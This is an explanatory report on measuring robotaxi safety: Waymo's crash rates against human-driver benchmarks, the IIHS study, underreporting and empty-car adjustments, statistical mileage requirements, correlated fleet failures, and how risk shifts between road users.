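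The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. Waymo reports that its cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

These figures also show roughly how much newer cars reduce claims. If Waymo's property claims rate is 12 per cent of the general rate and 14 per cent of the rate for newer cars, then newer cars have about 14 per cent fewer property claims than cars in general. The same calculation gives about 20 per cent fewer injury claims. New equipment therefore accounts for only a small part of Waymo's advantage on this measure. But liability claims depend partly on who was at fault, so they do not measure how often the cars crash.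 The most direct test for a risk subsidy would compare the same model of car when driven by the computer and when driven by a person.

### Which crashes

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required developers to report crashes under a Standing General Order. Until June 2025 they had to report almost any physical contact. One report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Records of human drivers' crashes come mostly from the police, and people typically have to report a crash only if it injures someone or does more than about $1,000 of damage.

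Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes on public roads in the IIHS data, or about 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Comparing these rates directly would make Waymo look more dangerous than human drivers.

Waymo partly corrects for underreporting by raising the human crash rate. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo in effect multiplies the police-reported rate by about 1.5 (1/0.68). The correction is based on a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities and that the correction has no simple confidence interval. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by counting only crashes that cause serious injury or set off an airbag, since these are more likely to be reported, but this leaves far fewer crashes to analyse.

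Towing can be a misleading measure of crash severity, even though it looks objective. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 federal reports in which only the autonomous vehicle needed towing, and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Damage alone would produce the opposite pattern, because other drivers run into autonomous vehicles much more often than the reverse. Companies tow a car that can no longer drive itself, however light the damage. An assessor who treats every tow as a sign of a serious crash would therefore overstate the harm.

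A fair comparison must also use the same unit for human drivers and robotaxis. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its record should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would make a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers look about 75 per cent worse than them.

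### The IIHS study

Teoh and colleagues addressed the reporting problem by reading the reports themselves. They started with 1,692 federal records covering all developers from July 2021 to December 2024, and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They excluded about a quarter of these because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving it, or the event did not count as a crash. This left 736 incidents with a usable narrative.

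The three researchers then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company name on the side of the car. If an airbag had gone off, they decided that a reasonable person would have reported the crash. If someone had complained of pain but left the scene, they considered a report unlikely. At least two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

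They judged 80 crashes reportable and 79 possibly reportable, and counted both groups. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Over about 50 million driverless miles, the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Their injury crash rate was 0.28 per million miles, 81 per cent lower than the human rate of 1.49.

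The results varied between cities. Waymo's rate for all reportable crashes was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but Waymo had only two such crashes there in about half a million miles.

San Francisco's weaker result may partly reflect how human crashes are recorded. Injury crashes made up 53 per cent of recorded human crashes there, compared with 29 per cent in Phoenix, which is consistent with fewer minor crashes being reported to the police in San Francisco. Arizona also has a lower damage threshold for reporting crashes, $300 compared with California's $1,000, which adds minor crashes to Phoenix's total. The results are much more similar for injury crashes alone, with Waymo's rate 81 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 77 per cent lower in Los Angeles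 and 76 per cent lower in San Francisco.

The method's weakness is that it relies on judgement. According to federal records, the police were involved in 68 per cent of the crashes that the researchers called reportable, 42 per cent of the possible ones and 16 per cent of those they rejected, so their judgements at least follow the right pattern. They rejected 308 driverless Waymo crashes, and Waymo's advantage would disappear only if they were wrong about 139 of them. If the police were involved in 16 per cent of the 308, and those crashes should all have counted, Waymo's rate would still be 44 per cent below the human one.

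Jang used a language model to apply a written version of the "reasonable person" test and judged 27 per cent of comparable crashes at least possibly reportable, close to the institute's 22 per cent. But the companies write the crash narratives, and Jang found omissions in them. In 46 per cent of the 512 crashes where a separate field named a police agency, the model answered "not reportable" because the narrative never mentioned the police. The companies' wording also affected who seemed to have hit whom. The recorded points of contact showed that the autonomous vehicle had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model, reading the companies' accounts, agreed in only seven. People reading the same accounts might do better, but an assessor should check the accounts against the recorded data.

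### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's published safety data cover 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Compared with its human benchmark, Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes, 82 per cent fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The 95 per cent figure is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

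Waymo's vehicles have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. The reduction has changed little as the fleet has grown. Kusano et al. (2023) found an 80 per cent reduction over the first 7.1 million miles.

Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes the company's claim that its robotaxis are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". That fits the figures for serious injuries, but for all injury crashes the ratio is 5.6 (3.77 divided by 0.67).

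Waymo's 82 per cent reduction is almost the same as the IIHS's 81 per cent, although the rates Waymo used for its own cars and for human drivers are both about two and a half times higher than the IIHS's. The IIHS removed minor crashes from Waymo's record, whereas Waymo kept its own minor injuries and added unreported ones to the human record. The agreement between these two ways of closing the reporting gap is good evidence that neither created Waymo's advantage, though both depend on the mileage and crash reports that Waymo supplies.

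An assessor can also remove Waymo's adjustments to see how much they affect the result. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark falls from 3.77 to 2.56. Without the street weighting as well, it falls to about 2.0, assuming the weighting still has the 29 per cent effect measured in 2024. Waymo's injury rate would then be 66 per cent below the benchmark instead of 82 per cent.

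### Why the San Francisco benchmarks differ

The two overall figures agree, but the figures for San Francisco differ widely. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles there, while Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71. Removing the correction for unreported crashes from Waymo's benchmarks shows how unusual the city is.

| City | Human injury crashes per million miles, IIHS | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's benchmark without the underreporting correction | Remaining ratio to IIHS |
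|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.0 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.0 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.6 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 4.56 | 3.6 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction accounts for the whole difference, unless other differences happen to cancel each other out. In San Francisco, it accounts for a factor of about 1.5 out of 5.3 and leaves a factor of 3.6 unexplained.

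Weighting towards the streets that Waymo uses may explain part of the remaining difference. If the effect in San Francisco is the same as the factor of 1.29 that Waymo measured across all its cities, a factor of about 2.8 is still unexplained. The effect could well be larger in San Francisco because its centre is so dense.

Differences between years explain little of the remaining factor. The human rate in the IIHS data was 1.39 in 2022 and 2023 and fell to 1.09 in 2024. Injury crashes barely changed, but the official estimate of miles driven rose from 8.2 billion to 10.5 billion, which Teoh and colleagues suspect may reflect a data error or a change in state reporting. Using 1.39 for all three years would reduce the remaining factor only to about 2.5.

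By elimination, most of the remaining difference probably comes from the area covered. The IIHS used the whole San Francisco urbanised area, which includes Oakland and other nearby places, while Waymo's service in those years lay roughly within San Francisco County. Waymo builds its benchmark from data for the counties where it operates. The split between area and street weighting is rough because both adjust for the greater danger of dense city streets. Waymo also counts only passenger vehicles, whereas the IIHS counted all types.

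Waymo's benchmark is closer to the conditions its cars face. The IIHS chose a simpler one that other researchers can reproduce from public data, and defends it by arguing that people drive throughout the urbanised area. Its benchmark is useful as a severe test. Waymo's current San Francisco injury-crash rate of 0.67 is 90 per cent lower than Waymo's own benchmark of 6.71 and 47 per cent lower than the IIHS benchmark of 1.27. The second comparison is too harsh on Waymo, because its figure includes minor injuries that the police may never have heard about and the human figure does not. Correcting the human figure for unreported crashes gives a reduction of 64 per cent. Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in every comparison, but they could have about half as many or a tenth as many, depending on the benchmark.

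The differences between cities in Waymo's own results also come mainly from the benchmark. Waymo's injury rate ranges from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. A company could therefore report a larger percentage reduction by moving into more dangerous districts, without its cars driving any better, though the people who live in those districts would still benefit.

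### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, whereas a robotaxi often has nobody. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. Nobody was hurt in 25 of those 31 crashes (81 per cent), compared with 18 of the 33 in which the car had passengers (55 per cent). A robotaxi can therefore have fewer injury crashes than a human driver without being any better at avoiding collisions.

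People were hurt, or may have been, in 15 of the 33 crashes with passengers. As a rough correction, we can apply that share to all 64 crashes, which gives about 29 with a known or possible injury, or 0.58 per million miles. That is 61 per cent below the human rate of 1.49, rather than 81 per cent below. The estimate is pessimistic because it counts every Waymo crash with an injury of unknown severity but leaves such crashes out of the human total.

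Jang compared crash severity by the share of crashes that injured someone, which was 28 per cent for driverless cars and 66 per cent for human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised the driverless share to 44 per cent, so empty vehicles explained about 42 per cent of the gap. Jang warns that trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route, time and speed, so this correction also introduces some bias.

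Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside its cars, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Its 82 per cent reduction in airbag crashes gives good reason to think that most of the advantage is real. Empty cars distort an assessment of how well the computer drives, but they are a benefit if the assessor wants to count how many people get hurt, because fewer people are exposed to crashes. Extra traffic from robotaxis could reduce or reverse that benefit.

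### Developers that publish no mileage

None of these calculations is possible for most of Waymo's competitors, because federal rules require developers to report crashes but not miles. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) identifies Waymo as the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage. The IIHS counted 53 crashes involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, of which ten were at least possibly reportable. Without Zoox's mileage, nobody outside the company can tell whether ten is a good record.

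Tesla has published crash rates for its driver-assistance software, which a person supervises. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) explains that a developer's comparison with national crash rates can mislead because the driving environment, the age of the vehicles and the definition of a crash often differ. Tesla and Zoox both disclose less than Waymo about their driverless miles.

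Jang avoided the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types instead of the number of crashes. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path also made up a smaller share. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. Among human drivers, the two numbers are equal. This method covers every developer that files reports, but a company whose cars crashed twice as often in every category would get the same result.

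Teoh and colleagues want developers to report mileage in a standard form by month, place and type of operation. They also say that reading crash narratives one by one will not be feasible as fleets grow. The 2025 change to the federal order raised its damage threshold closer to the one for police reports, so fewer crashes will have to be reported and there will be fewer narratives to read. A fall in reported crashes after June 2025 is therefore not in itself evidence of safer driving.

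Even good data would not fully settle whether to deploy. Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a deployment safe, and that their results may not hold for other companies or for places Waymo has yet to enter. Waymo likewise uses the crash comparison to check its performance after deployment, and relies on its safety case to decide whether a new software version is safe enough to release. The 271.3 million miles combine many versions of the hardware and software, so the cars now on the road may perform better or worse than the average over those miles.

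## Working out how much the record proves

Any crash record depends partly on luck. Suppose a fleet averages one fatal crash per 100 million miles over the long run. If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, the fleet's chance of having no fatal crashes over *m* miles is e^(−*rm*), where *r* is its fatal crash rate per mile. Over 50 million miles, that is e^(−0.5), or 61 per cent. A fleet with twice that rate would still have a 37 per cent chance of a clean record, so a clean record over that distance is only weak evidence that a fleet is the safer of the two.

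### The zero-event formula

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far a fleet must drive without a death before an assessor can rule out the human death rate. If *F* is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)^*n*. The assessor wants a fleet that is no safer than human drivers to get through the test at most one time in 20. Setting (1 − *F*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *F*). Because *F* is tiny, ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F*, which leaves:

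miles needed = −ln(0.05) / human rate ≈ 3 / human rate

If human drivers have 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, an autonomous fleet would have to drive about 272 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles, which would take 100 test cars about 12.5 years if they drove day and night at 25 mph. More common harms need far less driving, with 3.9 million miles required without a reported injury and 1.6 million without a reported crash.

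The 95 per cent confidence in this test means that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would fail at least 95 per cent of the time. People often misread it as a 95 per cent chance that the fleet is safer than human drivers. The confidence level is a choice, and at 50 per cent, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, about 64 million miles would be enough.

### Proving a given improvement

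The zero-event test assumes a perfect record. For a fleet that has some deaths but fewer than human drivers would, Kalra and Paddock use:

miles needed = λ × (2.49 / (*H* − λ))²

Here *H* is the human death rate, λ is the fleet's true rate, and 2.49 is the value that gives 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement. The formula squares the gap between the two rates, so halving a small gap roughly quadruples the miles needed.

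A fleet 20 per cent safer than human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles to show the improvement, and one 5 per cent safer would need to drive 215 billion. If the assessor accepted an even chance of missing the improvement, 5 billion miles would be enough for the fleet that is 20 per cent safer. Estimating a death rate similar to the human one to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate requires about 96 deaths. All these figures assume the human rate is known exactly, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

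The number of miles needed to show that a fleet is safer than human drivers depends on how much safer it is, so critics who cite billions of miles should state the improvement they assume. A fleet with a death rate 80 per cent below the human one would have an 87 per cent chance of being shown to be safer in a test of about 580 million miles that allowed up to two deaths. That distance was impractical for a test fleet of 100 cars, but a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would cover it in less than three years.

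Those miles would be driven on public roads with paying passengers, though, and Kalra and Paddock were asking whether developers could prove safety before release. They concluded that developers could not, and that is still true for deaths. They hoped that simulation and other methods would fill the gap, but Betschinske and colleagues reviewed such methods in 2025 and found none that could fully replace road testing.

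### Waymo's record on serious injuries

Waymo had about three serious or fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, against 58 expected from human drivers. Allowing for luck, a 95 per cent confidence interval puts the true average for that distance between 0.6 and 8.8 crashes. If the average were 0.6, three or more crashes would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time. If it were 8.8, three or fewer would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time. These limits are about 1 and 15 per cent of the 58 expected, which gives a reduction of between 85 and 99 per cent.

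The assessor therefore can't tell whether Waymo's cars are seven times or nearly a hundred times less likely than human drivers to be in a serious crash, but chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The interval would include the human rate only if the benchmark were more than six times too high. Waymo's benchmarks and the IIHS's differed most for injury crashes in San Francisco, by a factor of 5.3.

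The interval accounts only for chance. Waymo relies on police reports to decide which injuries were serious, and classes a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time for publication. If three of the unknown crashes had caused serious injuries, the reduction would fall from 95 to 90 per cent, so an assessor should ask how many unknowns there are.

The record is weaker evidence when divided by city. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none there. The strength of that evidence depends on how many serious crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

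| Area | Waymo's miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0.004% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% |

In Atlanta, a fleet that drove no better than local people would have the same perfect record about one time in seven.

### What the record shows about deaths

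In the data that Teoh and colleagues collected for the IIHS, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is about twice the national death rate, partly because it counts vehicles in fatal crashes rather than deaths, which is the fair way to compare human drivers with a robotaxi fleet. Waymo had no fatal crashes in 50 million driverless miles through the end of 2024. At the human rate, the expected number would have been about 1.1 and the chance of none would have been e^(−1.1), or one in three, so the clean record was weak evidence that Waymo's rate was lower.

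Over the 271.3 million miles to June 2026, the same human rate implies about six fatal crashes. Waymo includes these among its serious crashes, and its city figures imply two such crashes in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. Waymo's cars had therefore been in at most three fatal crashes on city streets, unless others are among the unknowns. Kalra and Paddock's method extends to records that include deaths, and gives these distances for 95 per cent confidence:

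| Fatal crashes on the record | Miles needed to beat 1.09 deaths per 100 million | Miles needed to beat 2.2 fatal involvements per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

Waymo's 271 million miles would be enough to prove that it beats the IIHS rate if at most one of its three serious crashes was fatal. The record would fall just short of proof if two were fatal, and well short if all three were. Even three fatal crashes would be only half the number expected from human drivers, so the record favors Waymo in every case, even where it doesn't prove the point. An assessor can find out how many were fatal, because Waymo lists the federal report number of each crash and those reports record whether anyone died.

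The IIHS rate may also be too high for Waymo's routes, since far more of the human crashes happened on faster roads. If the human rate on the streets Waymo uses were half the IIHS rate, each distance in the right-hand column would double, and Waymo's mileage would fall just short of the distance needed even with no deaths.

Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, calls the idea that robotaxis already save lives "factually unsupported". The published figures make it likely but do not yet establish it, and a few crashes could move the result either way. Many of those crashes would depend on what other drivers do. In July 2026, after the period Waymo's data cover, a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian pushing a cart, then swerved into oncoming traffic and struck a Waymo, according to the company's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured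 in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). Waymo's method and the human benchmark both count the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence, whoever caused it.

### Whether lesser crashes predict deaths

If deaths are too rare to count, an assessor might estimate them from injuries. A fleet with far fewer injuries will probably also have fewer deaths. Kalra and Paddock cite alcohol as a factor in 41 per cent of fatal crashes and distraction in 10 per cent, and a computer driver is never drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo's advantage has also been larger in worse crashes. In the IIHS data, its crash rate was 63 per cent below the human rate for crashes without injury and 81 per cent below for crashes with a non-fatal injury.

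That pattern also means that no fixed ratio connects minor crashes to severe ones. In Waymo's benchmark, about 5.7 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes are serious or fatal. At that rate, Waymo's 183 or so injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but they included three. Using the human ratio therefore overestimated Waymo's serious crashes, but estimating its deaths from its serious injuries in the same way could produce a figure that is too low.

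The mix of crashes matters as well. Most of the fall in airbag crashes comes from collisions at intersections, where Waymo had 12 against 241 expected, and from single-vehicle crashes, where it had none against 54 expected. It had nine head-on collisions against 13 expected, which is compatible with no improvement. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. If most of a fleet's remaining crashes are of this kind, the share that kill someone could be very different from the share for human drivers, who crash in all sorts of ways.

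A low injury rate is therefore a reason to expect fewer deaths, but it doesn't establish how many fewer. It also isn't evidence about new kinds of failure, such as a cyberattack, that might kill people without first causing a run of minor injuries.

### Adding engineering evidence to the miles

The zero-event test leaves out everything the assessor knew about the car before its first mile. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge by giving each possible failure rate a prior probability, which the assessor then updates using the driving record. But when the record contains few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which nobody can justify in detail.

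Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, deal with this by asking the assessor for much less. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states an engineering goal (say, a death rate 100 times lower than the human one), their confidence that the car meets it, and a lowest possible rate, which is above zero because even a perfect computer driver can have a tyre burst. Infinitely many priors fit those statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

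They prove that this worst prior contains only two possibilities, a car that meets the goal and one that does not. With no deaths on the record, the least favourable choice puts the good car exactly at the goal, *ε*, and the bad car just above the rate that the assessor wants to rule out, *p*. If *θ* is the prior confidence in the goal and *c* the confidence required at the end, the theorem reduces to:

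miles needed = ln[*c*(1 − *θ*) / ((1 − *c*)*θ*)] / (*p* − *ε*)

For a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a goal 100 times lower and a final confidence of 95 per cent, the results are:

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

An assessor who starts out undecided needs almost exactly the mileage from the zero-event formula. Good engineering evidence can cut it to a quarter.

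But with Zhao and colleagues' illustrative floor of one death in 10^15 miles, a single death would erase this advantage. It would raise the requirement in the last row from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while the ordinary test would require 435 million. Under the worst-case prior, a good car almost never kills anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car is bad. A first fatal crash would therefore set a developer back further if it relies on strong prior confidence.

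The prior confidence needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation, checks on the simple safety subsystems that bring a car to a stop, and the history of similar systems that passed similar checks. They acknowledge that engineers cannot yet prove that the design of machine-learning software is correct, and driverless cars have only a short history. A developer that claims 90 per cent confidence is asking the assessor to trust its safety case.

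### One software version

Waymo's record combines many software releases, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that test miles can support a reliability claim only for the version that drove them. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and keeps one version for eight weeks, or 32 million miles. Waymo's published rates, with the IIHS rate for fatal crashes, give these expected numbers:

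| Harm | Expected at the human rate | Expected at Waymo's average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 121 | 21 |
| Airbag crashes | 52 | 9 |
| Serious or fatal crashes | 6.7 | 0.4 |
| Fatal crashes | 0.7 | at most 0.4 |

An assessor could easily check injury and airbag crashes for that version alone. With 21 injury crashes, the interval for the reduction would run from 73 to 89 per cent. The assessor could check serious crashes more roughly, since two or fewer would show that the version was better than human drivers. The assessor could not check deaths at all, because a version as deadly as human drivers would have an even chance of finishing its eight weeks without a death.

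The assessor would also want to know whether the new version was worse than the old ones, which is harder to establish. Suppose 30 injury crashes trigger an investigation, a total that an average version would reach less than 5 per cent of the time. A version that injured people twice as often as average would almost certainly trigger one, but a version that was 50 per cent worse would fail to do so a third of the time. If serious crashes tripled, the fleet would have about one serious crash in eight weeks, which is not unusual enough to notice. The results would be complete only when the developer was about to replace the version.

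Combining data from different versions gives a more precise average but can make a bad release hard to notice. If one version had driven 32 million of Waymo's miles and injured people three times as often as the average, the combined injury rate would have been 0.83 per million miles instead of 0.67. That would still have been 78 per cent below the human benchmark.

Waymo defends combining data from different versions of its system by pointing out that safety researchers routinely do the same for older technology, such as when they group several manufacturers' automatic brakes. It also argues that a good record builds confidence in the process that approves each release. This second argument is better because it makes clear that a long run of good versions is evidence about Waymo's engineering and testing. That evidence applies to the next version as long as Waymo develops and tests it in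 the same way. Teoh and colleagues likewise see the similar results of earlier studies as a sign that Waymo has maintained its level of safety as the technology changed.

Confidence still falls with each change. Suppose that, after seeing the record, an assessor is 95 per cent confident that the old version beats human drivers and 90 per cent confident that the new version is at least as safe as the old. Confidence that the new version beats human drivers could then be as low as 85 per cent (95 minus the 10 per cent chance that the update made it worse). After three such updates without new evidence, it could be as low as 65 per cent. Zhao and colleagues develop a fuller method that calculates the least favourable result consistent with partial knowledge of the failure rates before and after a change.

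A trend of steady improvement cannot fill this gap. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) fitted software growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, when a human driver took over. They found the models potentially useful for planning tests. The 2020 paper argues against basing safety decisions on such trends, which a single update can reverse.

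### Freeways, snow and new cities

Moving a system to a new place raises the same problem as changing its software. Waymo's comparison omits freeways, and proving safety there separately may take longer. Under the zero-event formula, proof requires more miles where human drivers have fewer deaths per mile, as on Pennsylvania's turnpike. A road with a fifth of the death rate requires five times as many miles.

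Waymo's comparison can also miss harm because it leaves out freeway crashes and crashes in which nothing touches its car. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Understanding AI reports that an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The comparison would exclude this crash for both reasons. Police data generally leave out human-driven cars that nothing touched, so the no-contact rule treats both sides alike, but a fleet that tends to stop in bad places could benefit from it.

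Waymo acknowledges that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own record nor the human benchmark includes driving in snow. More miles in Phoenix would not change that, and an assessor in a snowy city would have to rely on engineering evidence and a small local trial.

Waymo is more likely to do well in new cities with similar roads and weather. Its injury-crash rate is 65 to 90 per cent below the human benchmark in all five of its areas. If the assessor treats each area as one trial and applies the zero-event reasoning, five successes out of five show with 95 per cent confidence only that Waymo would beat human drivers in at least 55 per cent of such places (0.05^(1/5) = 0.55). That figure is too pessimistic because it ignores how large the margins were. Waymo also chose the five areas, which makes the figure too generous in one respect. It is reasonable to expect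 a good result in San Diego, but the first few million miles driven there would be better evidence than another 50 million in Phoenix.

### When crashes share a cause

All the calculations so far assume that one crash does not make another more likely. This is reasonable for human drivers, since one person's mistake in Phoenix has no effect on a stranger in Austin. But driverless cars in a fleet share software, maps and a mobile network, and a single failure in any of these could cause many crashes in one day.

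Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles a year and has one ordinary fatal crash a year, where human drivers would have 4.4. Suppose also that each year there is a one-in-ten chance that a fault shared across the fleet causes 50 more. The fleet would then average six fatal crashes a year in the long run, 36 per cent more than human drivers. But in nine years out of ten it would appear 77 per cent safer than human drivers, and there is a 35 per cent chance that the fault would not appear for a whole decade. A confidence interval calculated from any year without the fault would be too narrow to include the long-run average.

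More cars would not reveal the problem sooner, because the fault would affect them all at once. The assessor would need about 29 fault-free years to show with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly chance was below one in ten. If the danger came from updates, the assessor would count updates instead of years, and would need about 300 trouble-free ones to show with the same confidence that fewer than one in 100 caused a disaster. The useful sample is the number of different updates, power cuts and storms the fleet has been through, which grows much more slowly than its mileage.

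*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to failures that may be linked. It includes both the chance that a run of the software fails and the chance that a failure is immediately followed by another, and the assessor states how confident they are that failures cluster. Clustering makes a clean record less informative because failures come in fewer groups with longer gaps between them. In a simple model with these two chances, if half of all failures were immediately followed by another, a fleet would need 550 million clean miles instead of 275 million to prove the same average failure rate.

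## Checking who bears the remaining risk

Total harm can fall while harm to some group rises, which safety researchers call risk transfer. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, imagines an autonomous vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 900, but walking becomes more dangerous.

An autonomous system could have a very good overall record and still increase the risk to one group. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected from human drivers. Nine of these were crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected. If the cars had instead had 100 injury crashes with cyclists, over 50 per cent more than expected from human drivers, and the same number of other crashes, their total would still have been 73 per cent below the human one.

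In Koopman and Widen's school-bus case, American road deaths fall by half, from roughly 39,000 a year to 19,500, but all the remaining victims are children, so children are in far more danger than before. But if 100 children a year died at school buses, and those deaths continued while all other road deaths stopped, children would account for every remaining death without being in more danger. An assessor looking for risk transfer should therefore compare each group's risk with its risk under human drivers, rather than look at its share of the remaining harm.

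Koopman later offered a version in which deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 are children in school-zone crossings. The cars are also speeding and running red lights, so a reader who recoils from it may be reacting to the reckless driving as much as to who dies.

### Splitting the record

To find a transfer of risk, the assessor splits the results by type of road user, place, time and driving conditions, and compares each part with the same part of human drivers' results. Each comparison needs a suitable unit. In Goodall's American figures, buses kill twice as many people outside the vehicle as cars do per mile driven (1.6 against 0.8 per 100 million miles), but slightly fewer per hour, because buses are slower. A bus that carries more than twice as many people as a car also kills fewer people outside the vehicle per passenger-mile.

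Robotaxis have the opposite problem, since they drive many miles with nobody inside. Suppose a fleet injures 40 per cent fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do, but drives half its miles empty. For each mile with a passenger, it will injure 20 per cent more pedestrians than a human-driven car that is never empty (0.6 × 2 = 1.2).

Outside researchers could fairly easily check whether Waymo's cars crash more often per mile in poorer districts than in richer ones. Waymo publishes its mileage for small areas of each city and the postal codes of its crashes, except for a gap in the summer of 2025, when the federal form left the codes out.

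Time of day is harder to check, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. Jang describes a 2024 study in which Abdel-Aty and Ding avoided this problem by matching 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. The automated vehicles did better in most conditions, but their crashes were 5.25 times more frequent at dawn and dusk. Because the study also included driver-assistance cars, which a person supervises, this result is better treated as a reason to examine dawn and dusk separately than as a finding about robotaxis. In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues counted dawn and dusk as daylight, so their lighting figures would not reveal such a problem.

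An assessor needs enough crashes to judge the risk to a small group. As a rough guide, human drivers would be expected to have about ten crashes with that group over the same distance. If a fleet doubled the group's risk, the assessor would then have about an 84 per cent chance of seeing 16 or more crashes, which is a statistically clear increase. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would still reach 16 crashes by chance 4.9 per cent of the time, so an assessor who checks 20 such groups has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that appears clearly worse off. The assessor can guard against this by checking that group again using only crashes that happen after the first check.

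### Cyclists, pedestrians and motorcyclists

Teoh and colleagues found three reportable crashes between driverless Waymo cars and cyclists in about 50 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 2.5 over the same distance, so the Waymo rate was 19 per cent higher (a rate ratio of 1.19). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could be anywhere from 62 per cent lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. With two crashes instead of three, the Waymo rate would have been 21 per cent lower than the human rate.

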